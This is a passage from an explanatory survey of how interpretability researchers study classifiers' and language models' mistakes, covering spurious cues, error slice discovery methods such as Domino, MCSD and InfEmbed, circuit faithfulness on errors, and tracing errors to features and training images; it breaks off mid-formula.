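# Interpreting a model's mistakes specifically rather than its average behavior

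## Why study a model's mistakes separately from its average behavior?

Interpretability research tries to explain a machine-learning model's outputs, for example by identifying which parts of an image a classifier relied on or which internal computations led a language model to one word instead of another. Most of these explanations describe typical behavior. Researchers run the model on a large set of inputs, score what mattered in each case, and summarize the scores over the whole set. A good model is right most of the time, so the summary mostly describes how it gets things right. Error-conditioned analysis instead uses only the model's mistakes, or contrasts them with correct outputs, to find out what the mistakes have in common and what inside the model produced them.

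Much of the case for studying mistakes separately rests on one kind of fault, the *shortcut*, which is a model's reliance on a spurious cue. A *spurious cue* is a property of the input that goes with the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about. For example, people mostly photograph ducks on water, so in a collection of bird photos a watery background goes with the label "duck", even though the task is to identify the bird. A model can learn from data full of spurious cues without relying on them much.

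Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a worrying example from medicine. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals and happened to correlate with each hospital's pneumonia rate. They point out that test data often contain the same spurious cues as the training data. Average accuracy then stays high through all the usual checks but can drop sharply on images from elsewhere.

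### An invented example

In a made-up example, a classifier names the species in 1,000 bird photos. In 950 of them, the bird appears against the usual background for its species, and in the other 50 it does not.

| Photos | Number | Errors | Background's contribution to the score of the true species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 950 | 19 (2%) | +0.3 |
| Unusual background | 50 | 30 (60%) | −0.3 |

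The classifier gets 951 of the 1,000 photos right, an accuracy of 95.1%. The unusual photos make up 5% of the set but account for 30 of the 49 errors, or 61%. If their error rate were 2%, like that of the usual photos, they would account for one error.

The 50 unusual photos form an *error slice*, a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model does worse than on the rest. In this example we know the property in advance, but in practice nobody has labeled the backgrounds. Finding such groups automatically, without a list of properties to check, is called *slice discovery*.

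The last column of the table holds attributions, each for a single photo. An *attribution* is a score for how much an input part or internal component contributed to a given output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attribution as a way of distributing credit or blame for a prediction. To get an *aggregate explanation*, researchers average or summarize the scores over all inputs, including those the model got wrong. For the background, the average is (950 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.3) / 1,000, or +0.27. Anyone who saw only this average would conclude that the background is helpful evidence, which is true for 95% of the photos.

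The average over the 49 errors alone is (19 × 0.3 − 30 × 0.3) / 49, or about −0.07, compared with about +0.29 over the 951 correct answers. The sign flips, but −0.07 is small and easy to overlook because it pools two kinds of mistake. In 30 photos, the background pulled the classifier away from the right species. In the other 19, the background helped, but the classifier still went wrong, perhaps because the bird was blurred or half hidden. Averaging over only the errors is therefore just a first step, and the next is to separate errors that have different causes.

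Researchers can also choose whether to average signed attributions or their absolute values. The formula in *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) allows either. With absolute values, the background would score 0.3 in every group of photos, among errors and correct answers alike. These scores would show that the background matters, but not which way it pushes the model's output.

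### Why shortcuts show up in errors

A model that uses a cue as a shortcut is right when the cue agrees with the label and wrong when it doesn't. If they agree in 95% of the data, the model appears to have learned the task on those examples, and the evidence that it hasn't is in the other 5%.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed an extreme case mathematically. In their data, each input is a string of values, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, and the third value is a cue that matches the label in all but a small share of inputs. A predictor that uses only the cue is right whenever the cue matches the label and wrong whenever it doesn't. They proved that a simple neural network, after ordinary training, approaches this behavior as the strings get longer, provided that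 the share of mismatched inputs shrinks toward zero. They also have preliminary evidence that when this share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the real rule too, while retaining the cue. Such a network makes fewer of the errors that would reveal the cue, and some shortcuts cause no errors in the test data.

The errors follow a pattern. According to *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), a classifier is most likely to confuse examples that share a cue, such as a forest background, but belong to different classes. It tends to label a duck in a forest as a forest bird.

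Trained classifiers behave less neatly than the theory predicts. Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset built by pasting birds onto pictures of water or land. Its training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*). *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier on Waterbirds for a limited time, collected the training images it got wrong, and counted how many came from each group. The classifier got 87.5% of the waterbirds on land wrong. That group made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the errors, about 16 times its share. Landbirds on water appeared among the errors at seven times their share, and landbirds on land hardly appeared at all.

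In the same counts, waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label, were also overrepresented among the errors, by a factor of 2.4. Because this group is large, that factor implies that it made up about half of all the errors. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because the waterbird label is rare, applying to only 23% of the training images. Across the four datasets they studied, the lowest-accuracy group's share of the errors ranged from 2.2 to 15.9 times its share of the data. The lowest figure came from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious cue.

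The gap between average and worst-group accuracy has persisted. When Roder and Schweighofer trained a standard image classifier on Waterbirds, it classified 93.6% of the test images correctly overall and 74.9% in its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a general model that takes images and text, scored 86.5% and 70.6%. It had no training on the dataset and was instructed to ignore the background. Its lower worst-group score does not prove that it relies on backgrounds, since some of the birds may be harder to recognize.

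An error slice is thus a clue to a cause, which may not be a shortcut. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) names three common causes: a spurious cue, a kind of input that is rare in the training data, and a kind that is often mislabeled. Its example of a spurious cue is the chest drain, a device that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs have relied on the drain, and they often err on patients without one, where a missed diagnosis could be fatal. A doctor can understand and act on a group like "patients without a chest drain." *Coherence* is the extent to which the members of a discovered group share one property, as these patients do.

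### Inside the model

The same questions arise about a model's internal workings as about parts of its input, such as the background. A *feature* is a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for some property. The bird classifier might have one for open water, which becomes more active the more water there is in the photo. Researchers generally think that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a few active features. People can interpret many of these features, which papers also call latents.

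*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The SAE turns a vector of internal activity x into a list of feature strengths a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and uses the list to rebuild an approximation x̂. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes strong activity across many features, which keeps most of them at zero for any one input. λ sets the balance between these penalties.

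*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see how the output changes. Suppose the classifier calls a forest bird on a lake a duck. If ablating the water feature makes it name the bird correctly, that feature contributed to the mistake. *Steering* means raising or lowering a feature inside the running model. For example, one could turn up the water feature on a photo of a forest bird among trees and see whether the answer moves toward "duck". Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every component, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of two million latents. They use attribution to estimate the effect of ablating each latent with much less computation.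 The estimate is based on how steeply the output changes when the latent's activity changes slightly.

Researchers usually average such internal scores over a dataset too, and explanations that pass tests on average can still miss the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, small sets of internal components that researchers propose as the explanation of how a model does a task. One task was to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, where the right answer is the recipient's name. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, ranks the wrong name higher on about 9 prompts in 1,000. The team kept only the circuit's components working, replaced the activity of the rest with an average, and checked whether the circuit still ranked the same name higher as the full model did. Four circuits matched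 the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it gets wrong.

With errors this rare, a circuit could miss all of them and still agree with the model on 99% of prompts. Circuits can also do worse on errors when errors are common. On a set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit that kept 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Part of the difference arises because the model often chooses wrong answers by a small margin, so any approximation is likely to change them. When the team compared right and wrong answers chosen by similar margins, several gaps narrowed, but those on the name task persisted.

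### Three kinds of method

Some methods group the errors and look for what each group has in common. *Domino* does this for images. For text, *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of questions about life-science images, uses a language model to assign one main failure mode to each task that a model failed. Other methods attribute the errors, tracing a wrong output back to the parts of the input or the model that contributed to it. *Contrastive attribution* traces the difference in score between the wrong token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model produced and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who use this method in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, argue that sorting failures by their outward appearance cannot settle the cause, because a model may give the same wrong answer after underweighting relevant words or overweighting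 irrelevant ones. Still other methods compare whole bad outputs with good ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled harmful and acceptable responses from one model to the same prompts, then looked for the latents that contributed more to the harmful responses. Because the prompt is the same in each pair, much of what the two responses share cancels out in the comparison.

### What counts as a mistake

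All of these methods need someone to decide which outputs are wrong. This is simple for a classifier, where a mistake is an output that differs from the reference label, the answer that a person or another trusted source has assigned to the input.

A text generator can often answer a question well in many ways. Researchers sometimes restrict it to a fixed list of candidates and count an error when it scores a wrong candidate highest, as in the GPT-2 experiments. Otherwise they need an automatic check, such as running the code that a model wrote, or a grader who judges the response against a written standard, which determines whether a response counts as harmful. A long answer can also go wrong at one point and then follow consistently from that error, so Tan and colleagues place the mistake at the first token where the output departs from a correct answer.

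A *reward model* is trained on human preferences to score responses, and developers use its scores to train other models. A score of 3.2 is neither right nor wrong by itself, so researchers test reward models on pairs of responses and count a mistake when the model gives the higher score to the response people rejected. If a reward model keeps scoring the longer response higher in pairs where people chose the shorter one, it may be using length as a shortcut.

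Reference answers can also be wrong, in which case a correct output is counted as a mistake. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model to describe what individual features respond to, and used another language model to grade the descriptions against reference labels from an automatic pipeline. The researchers then read 100 descriptions that had scored zero. Only about 27% were clear errors by the model being tested. Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5% and grader misjudgments for 11%, while the remaining 18% involved features that activate too rarely to characterize well.

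Bad labels distort an analysis of errors more than a measurement of accuracy. Suppose ten of the imaginary bird photos that the classifier named correctly had the wrong species label. Its measured accuracy would fall by one point, to 94.1%, but 10 of its 59 apparent mistakes, about one in six, would be correct answers.

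## How do algorithms find groups of images on which a classifier fails?

Nearly all slice discovery methods rely on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. These numbers act as coordinates that place the image in a space, where similar images tend to be close together. If a classifier fails on ducks in forests, those photos should be near each other, so an algorithm can search for regions where errors are common.

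### The problem and its two demands

Eyuboglu and colleagues define slice discovery as a task that takes a trained classifier h and a set of labeled images (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an image and y its label, and returns a set of slicing functions. Each function ψ takes an image and its label and returns 1 if the image belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. Because the label is part of the input, a slicing function can pick out ducks in forests without including other birds in forests.

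Each group has to meet two demands. The classifier must have a higher loss on it, and the group must be coherent. *Loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. It is near zero when the classifier gives the right label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, write the first demand as

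E[loss | ψ(x, y) = 1] > E[loss] + ε

Under one definition, a classifier fails on a group of images when its average loss inside the group exceeds its average over all images by more than a chosen margin ε. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) instead compares medical images that have an attribute with images of the same class that lack it. Otherwise, if a whole class were hard to classify, every attribute common in that class would look like a cause of errors.

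A group that meets only one of the two demands, high loss and coherence, is easy to find. For high loss, one can take the images with the highest loss. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) did this for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The resulting images had little in common, and many had odd labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a piece of pizza in a tree. Coherent groups are also easy to find, but the classifier does well on most of them.

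The labeled images should be held out from the classifier's training. A deep network often fits its training images almost perfectly, so its mistakes on them carry little information about how it will do on new ones, as Yu and colleagues point out. *Just Train Twice* did use training errors, but Liu and colleagues first limited the training so that some errors remained.

### Domino step by step

The Domino method (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) embeds the images, divides them into groups, and describes each group in words.

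The first step needs a network that places images and text in the same space. For ordinary photos, this is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It gives a photo and a fitting description similar embeddings. For chest X-rays, the team trained networks on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

The second step fits a mixture model, a statistical model which assumes that each image came from one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of the classifier's predictions. Fitting means choosing the groups that maximize

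Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here i indexes the images and j indexes the groups. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in group j. The other three terms measure how well the image's embedding zᵢ, its label yᵢ and the classifier's prediction ŷᵢ fit that group. The algorithm alternates between estimating which group each image belongs to and updating the groups to fit those estimates.

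The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with visual similarity. At γ = 0, the model ignores errors and groups images by appearance alone. Suppose a classifier predicts "duck" for a photo of a forest bird on a lake, and the photo could belong to either of two groups. In both groups, 90% of the images are labeled "forest bird", but the classifier predicts "duck" for 5% of the first group and 60% of the second. The prediction term therefore favors the second group by a factor of 12 when γ = 1. At γ = 10, the value used in the Domino paper, the factor is 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. Factors this large can be necessary because embeddings have many dimensions (Domino reduces large embeddings to 128), and small mismatches in each dimension multiply. The Domino paper advises lowering γ when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the classifier doesn't perform poorly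 on them.

Many of the resulting groups consist of correct predictions. Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those whose mix of predictions differs most from their mix of labels. If the other 10% of both imaginary groups are ducks, the second has 90% forest birds and 10% ducks by label, but 40% forest birds and 60% ducks by prediction. The differences add up to 1.0, compared with 0.1 for the first group, so Domino would keep the second. A group with equal numbers of ducks mistaken for forest birds and forest birds mistaken for ducks would score zero. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each group from images that mostly share one label and one prediction.

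In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. If that class is "duck", the difference should represent how these ducks differ from ducks in general. Domino then returns the candidate phrase whose embedding best matches this difference. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

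### How many planted slices Domino recovered

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed classifiers with known weaknesses, so they built 1,235 test cases from photos, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a trained model and at least one planted error slice. In some cases they made one kind of image rare, between 1% and 10% of its class. In others they mislabeled between 1% and 30% of the examples of one kind. In more than half of the cases they selected the data so that a spurious cue had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with the label. They kept a case only if the model's accuracy was clearly lower on the planted slice.

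Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also described the slices in words. For photos, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% of slices with a rare kind of image, 41% of those with a spurious cue and 39% of those with wrong labels.

The team also tried a baseline that uses no embeddings and sorts images by their true label and the classifier's answer, so that all ducks mistaken for forest birds form one group. Unexpectedly, this baseline beat Domino's mixture model on photos with a planted spurious cue, the cases that matter most for finding shortcuts. If a classifier relies heavily on the background, the ducks it mistakes for forest birds are mostly ducks in forests, so clustering can add little. However, the baseline doesn't identify the cue, so someone still has to look at the images and recognize it.

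The choice of embedding also mattered less for spurious cues. CLIP embeddings beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 points on the main measure across all photo cases with trained classifiers, but by much less for these cues. A classifier that uses a cue has to represent it internally, so its own embeddings are a reasonable place to look for it. CLIP did no better for these cues than a network trained only on images, so its shared space for images and text helped mainly with the descriptions.

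### What GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot cluster

Two earlier methods searched the classifier's own embeddings, taken from its last hidden layer. One is GEORGE, introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), which compresses and clusters the embeddings of each class separately. Every cluster counts as a group, even if the classifier does well on it, and no group can contain images from two classes. GEORGE was designed to train better classifiers, so its last step is to train a new one that does as well as possible on whichever cluster has the highest loss. Across four image tasks, this reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average. The same training with the true subclass labels reduced it by 51%.

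Sohoni and colleagues also argue that the search can work because a classifier computes its answer only from the last-layer embedding. If two kinds of duck photo had the same distribution of embeddings, the classifier would have the same error rate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore implies that their embeddings differ, and a bigger difference implies a clearer separation. Standard clustering algorithms still often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, so GEORGE first divides the images into too many clusters and then discards the spurious ones.

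Spotlight does not divide up the whole dataset. It looks for one compact region where the average loss is as high as possible. An image with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

This weight is 1 at the center μ and falls to 0 with distance, faster when τ is larger. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a minimum size S. Without that minimum, the region could shrink to the one image with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the images in their vision experiments. To find more regions, they reduce the loss of images already covered and search again.

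A Spotlight group can include images from several classes. On ImageNet, one group contained many kinds of tools and another many kinds of dogs, which the classifier had trouble telling apart. For a classifier that predicts the perceived gender of faces, the groups included faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow. The images in each of GEORGE's three worst clusters for the same classifier shared a label but little else. The team judged these groups by eye, which is weaker evidence than scoring them against known slices.

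Spotlight uses only the loss, which can be the same for a missed duck and for another bird mistaken for a duck. Domino distinguishes these errors because it models labels and predictions separately. A simpler way to make clustering sensitive to errors is to append the loss to each embedding as an extra dimension. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often failed, probably because the many other dimensions outweighed it.

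*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which avoids that problem by compressing the classifier's embeddings for one class to two dimensions. It then adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate and clusters the points. Each group therefore contains images of one class that are close together in the two-dimensional space and for which the classifier has similar confidence. PlaneSpot ranks groups by their error rate times their number of errors, so that a tiny group with a high error rate but few errors does not come first.

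### MCSD and the compactness condition

All these methods rely on clustering or a limit on shape to make groups coherent. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, MCSD, instead maximizes a quantity that includes a measure of coherence. It computes CLIP embeddings and links each image to its k nearest neighbors, setting qᵢⱼ to 1 if image j is among the neighbors of image i and to 0 otherwise. The *manifold compactness* of a group is the sum of qᵢⱼ over all pairs in the group, divided by the number of images in it. This is the average number of an image's nearest neighbors that are also in the group.

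The method uses neighbors to measure compactness because plain distances can be misleading. In CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, blond men are a narrower group than blond people, yet their embeddings have a larger variance (39.6 versus 36.2). The neighbor-based measure was higher for the narrower group in every such comparison the team checked.

MCSD gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximizes

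Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share of the dataset. The first sum rewards picking images with high loss, the second rewards picking neighbors together, and λ sets the balance. An isolated image with a high loss, such as the squirrel with the pizza, adds to the first sum but hardly at all to the second. The images with the largest weights form the group. To find a second group, the team removes the first and runs the algorithm again.

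MCSD was tested on dcbench, a public benchmark built from the Domino team's planted slices. The benchmark has 886 settings, each with a trained classifier, one set of images for finding slices and another for scoring the result. The score is precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most confidently placed images that belong to the planted slice.

| Method | Spurious cue | Rare kind of image | Wrong labels |
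|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

MCSD ranked first for every type of slice. It also had the highest compactness, but that is weaker evidence because compactness is part of what it maximizes. Slices with a spurious cue were the hardest for both MCSD and Domino.

The team also ran MCSD on a CelebA classifier without planting anything. The classifier recognized 76.4% of blond people as blond, but only 33.8% of those in the group that MCSD returned. A random sample from this group contained only men. This is consistent with the classifier using gender as a shortcut, since most blond people in the collection are women. Domino's group had nearly the same accuracy, 34.6%, but included both men and women, which made it harder to interpret.

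### HiBug2 and searching combinations of tags

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argue that finding groups first and naming them afterwards often produces groups that nobody can interpret. They quote a description from earlier research on such methods, "a photo of setup by banana". HiBug2 reverses the order. A GPT model that accepts images first proposes attributes that errors might depend on, partly by comparing pairs of images from the dataset. These attributes describe the main object, the background or the whole image (its sharpness, for example). The model then lists possible tags for each attribute and labels every image with the tags that apply. Images with the same combination of tags, such as "white" and "sitting", form a group, and those tags serve as its description.

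With 30 attributes and five tags for each, there are 507,500 ways to combine three tags, so checking every combination is slow. HiBug2 starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag never makes a group larger, so once a group has fewer than ten images, the algorithm can skip every combination that extends it. It can't do the same for a group with high accuracy, because that group may contain a smaller one with low accuracy. At the end, it removes any group on which the classifier does better than on the broader group it came from. For combinations of four tags, the search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

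The team applied HiBug2 to classifiers of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They counted a combination of three tags as an error slice if accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below overall accuracy. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, had 1,086 such slices. CLIP and BLIP, which were both trained on images and text, had 499 and 384. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the photo contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence, which looks like a shortcut.

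Counts like these overstate the number of separate faults. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 further on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on slices that shared one of the two tags rose from 84.0% to 86.2%. They conclude that distinct slices are not necessarily distinct bugs. Some slices may also be due to chance. ResNet-18 classified 78% of separate test images correctly. A classifier with that accuracy would score at least 20 points below its average on about 5% of random groups of ten images, and the search examines many small groups.

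HiBug2 also cannot find a group whose common property is missing from its list of attributes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that combinations of tags poorly describe relations between objects, which often cause errors when a model has to locate objects in a scene. Their method generates full hypotheses such as "bicycle lying on the ground", uses another model to score how well each image region fits the hypothesis, and checks whether errors become more likely as the fit improves.

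### What known slices can and cannot test

With planted slices, researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often a method finds it and vary one condition at a time. Plumb and colleagues did this with SpotCheck, a generator of simple synthetic images in which the task is to detect a square. They mislabeled all training images with certain properties, so the classifier learned to fail on exactly those images. They could then check coverage as well as precision. If a classifier fails on all zebras, a group that contains only "zebras with people" can have perfect precision at 10 even though it leaves out the other zebras. Their discovery rate counts a planted slice as found only if the groups that consist mostly of its images together cover most of it.

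PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted slices on this measure, Spotlight 79% and Domino 64%. All the methods did worse as the number of planted slices in one classifier rose from one to three. Earlier benchmarks, including the Domino team's, had mostly tested one slice at a time, so they may make the methods look better than they are. On real photos, even with looser criteria, the rates fell to 48% for PlaneSpot, 38% for Domino and 14% for Spotlight.

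The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck and last on dcbench. Spotlight scored only a little below Domino on dcbench's spurious cues, but it scored 5% to Domino's 53% on a standard Waterbirds classifier in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). Part of the reason may be that most methods have settings that strongly affect the results. Researchers can tune these only if they know the true slices, which they don't for a new classifier.

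Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether weaknesses planted through wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally. Slices that people annotated in real data avoid this problem, but they cover only properties that somebody thought to record. The groups in Waterbirds, for example, come from backgrounds that its makers chose. Yu and colleagues point out that scoring by predefined slices can miss failure patterns that the annotations do not capture.

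Unknown errors also distort the scores. A classifier trained on real photos has weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues dealt with this by adding cases with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the planted slice were random. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from the real failures of several object detectors. Three researchers defined 21 error slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching detection and segmentation errors to the definitions. The team then replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. Both solutions make the scores easier to interpret, but they remove the errors nobody anticipated, which are the ones a developer most needs help finding.

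A developer who runs one of these methods and finds no alarming group therefore learns little about whether the classifier has a serious weakness. Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices its creators had planted, and they warn that such tools could give a false sense of security.

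## How can an image classifier's mistakes be traced to a cause?

A phrase can describe a group of errors accurately without naming what the classifier responded to. Domino picks its phrases with CLIP, a separate model, so "bird on a lake" describes what the photos have in common as CLIP represents them. The classifier may have gone wrong because of the lake, the bird's size or something missing from the list of phrases. Some phrases are also inaccurate. Konforti and colleagues trained classifiers to tell women from men in CelebA photos and examined a group of misclassified women. Domino's explanation for the group was "man", and Bias-to-Text, another method that relies on outside models, produced "native".

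To find the cause of an error, researchers have to examine something the classifier used, such as its internal features or its training images. They can also build the classifier so that every answer depends on a list of named concepts.

### Switching off a single feature

The last layer of an image classifier scores each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the results. In ResNet-50, the features are 2,048 neurons in the layer before, too many for a person to inspect. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the trained features but fitted a new last layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They found that 20 to 30 features per class can be enough for ImageNet. The sparse layer used in their tests was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the original. When only the ten largest weights for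 each class were kept, accuracy was 69.8% with the sparse layer and 58.5% with the original, so a short list of features describes the sparse version much better.

For each misclassified image, they then computed a contrastive attribution for every feature:

γᵢ = W[p, i] · fᵢ − W[l, i] · fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, W[p, i] is its weight for the predicted class, and W[l, i] is its weight for the correct class. Because the last layer only adds up weighted features, these scores sum to the predicted class's lead over the correct class, apart from a constant for each class. Suppose the predicted class leads by 1.5 and one feature contributes 2.0 to that lead. Setting that feature to zero puts the correct class ahead by 0.5.

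On ImageNet, setting one feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's misclassifications. This shows that the model would have classified those images correctly without that feature, but not what the feature represents. Wong and colleagues therefore tested whether people could recognize the pattern. They used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people tend to find the features of such networks easier to interpret. In this network, setting one feature to zero corrected 26% of the errors, or 5,673 images.

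The team sampled 1,330 of these images and showed them to online workers without class names. Each image appeared beside two synthetic pictures, each generated to activate one feature strongly. One picture represented the feature that most favored the correct class, and the other represented either the feature behind the error or a random one. The workers marked the feature behind the error as matching the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In 60.1% of cases, they thought it matched better than the feature for the correct class.

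People could often see in the image what had triggered the wrong answer. In one case, the trigger was red tips, which the network associated with maracas, and the team suggests adding training images of maracas without them. But the test covered only errors that one feature could correct, which made up 26% of the network's errors. People recognized the pattern in 70.7% of the errors tested, or about 18% of all the network's errors if the sample was representative.

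The sparse layer also replaces part of the original network, so its faults may differ from the original's. The team checked this on a text model that flags toxic comments. The sparse version's features suggested that the model treated words for identity groups as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the sparse version's answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. It changed the original model's answer 62.2% of the time, so the original relied on the same shortcut.

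Other methods search the pixels of the misclassified image. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small region that leads the model to the right answer when the rest of the image is hidden. If there is one, something in the hidden part probably misled the model. However, a classifier can also go wrong because a cue it relies on is missing, and neither the pixels nor the active features of that image will reveal the missing cue.

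### Tracing errors to training images

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrated this problem with a classifier of sheep and cows. They put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep and left the test images unchanged. The classifier learned to use the square as a shortcut and often labeled sheep without it as cows. When they applied Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a prediction, to one of these mistakes, it mainly highlighted the sheep. This didn't reveal the shortcut, because the square appeared only in the training images.

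An *influence function* estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image were removed and the model retrained. For a training image z′ and a test image z, the estimate is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) gives how much the loss on image z changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly, and H adjusts for the curvature of the loss. The result is positive if training on z′ helped the model with z, and negative if it hurt.

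*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) treats two predictions as wrong for the same reason if the same training images influenced both in the same way. The two misclassified images need not share a visual property. The paper's method, InfEmbed, represents each test image as an embedding, typically of 100 numbers, so that the influence of one image on another is the dot product of their embeddings. It then groups the embeddings with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K centers.

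If one considers only the last layer's parameters and ignores curvature, the similarity of two test images is

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

where y is the true label written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the last-layer embedding. Suppose a classifier gives a duck a 20% chance of being a duck and an 80% chance of being a forest bird. Then y − p is (0.8, −0.8). For a second duck with the same mistake, the first bracket is 1.28. For a forest bird mistaken for a duck with the same confidence, it is −1.28, and for a duck correctly recognized with 95% confidence, it is only 0.08. InfEmbed thus tends to separate opposite mistakes without a setting like Domino's γ.

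On dcbench, the benchmark with planted slices, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and cause of error. For photos with a planted spurious cue, its precision at 10 was 55%, compared with 45% for Domino. On a version of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found more of the planted slices than PlaneSpot did (91% versus 85%), but its false discovery rate was about twice as high (15% versus 7%).

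InfEmbed can also list a group's *opponents*, the training images that most increased the loss on that group. Wang and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet test images and found 25 groups that each had at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy. One group contained both vine snakes and analog clocks. Its strongest opponents came from various classes, but all of them showed a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a snake. Few people would have guessed this common cause from the test images alone.

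The team also tested InfEmbed on a planted shortcut. They trained classifiers to estimate age groups from X-rays after adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty group. The test images had no marks. For each mark, the worst group InfEmbed found consisted of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of that group's opponents were marked training images from the same class. Training images usually help a model recognize others of their class, so this strongly suggests that something was wrong with the marked images. But every mid-puberty training image had the mark, so the list of opponents alone can't separate the mark from anything else those images shared. As the team acknowledges, the user still has to work out which property of the opponents caused the errors.

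Training Feature Attribution, Bacha and George's method, narrows this down by locating the responsible region of a training image. It scores a training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the test image's gradient:

S = cos(∇L(z), ∇L(z′))

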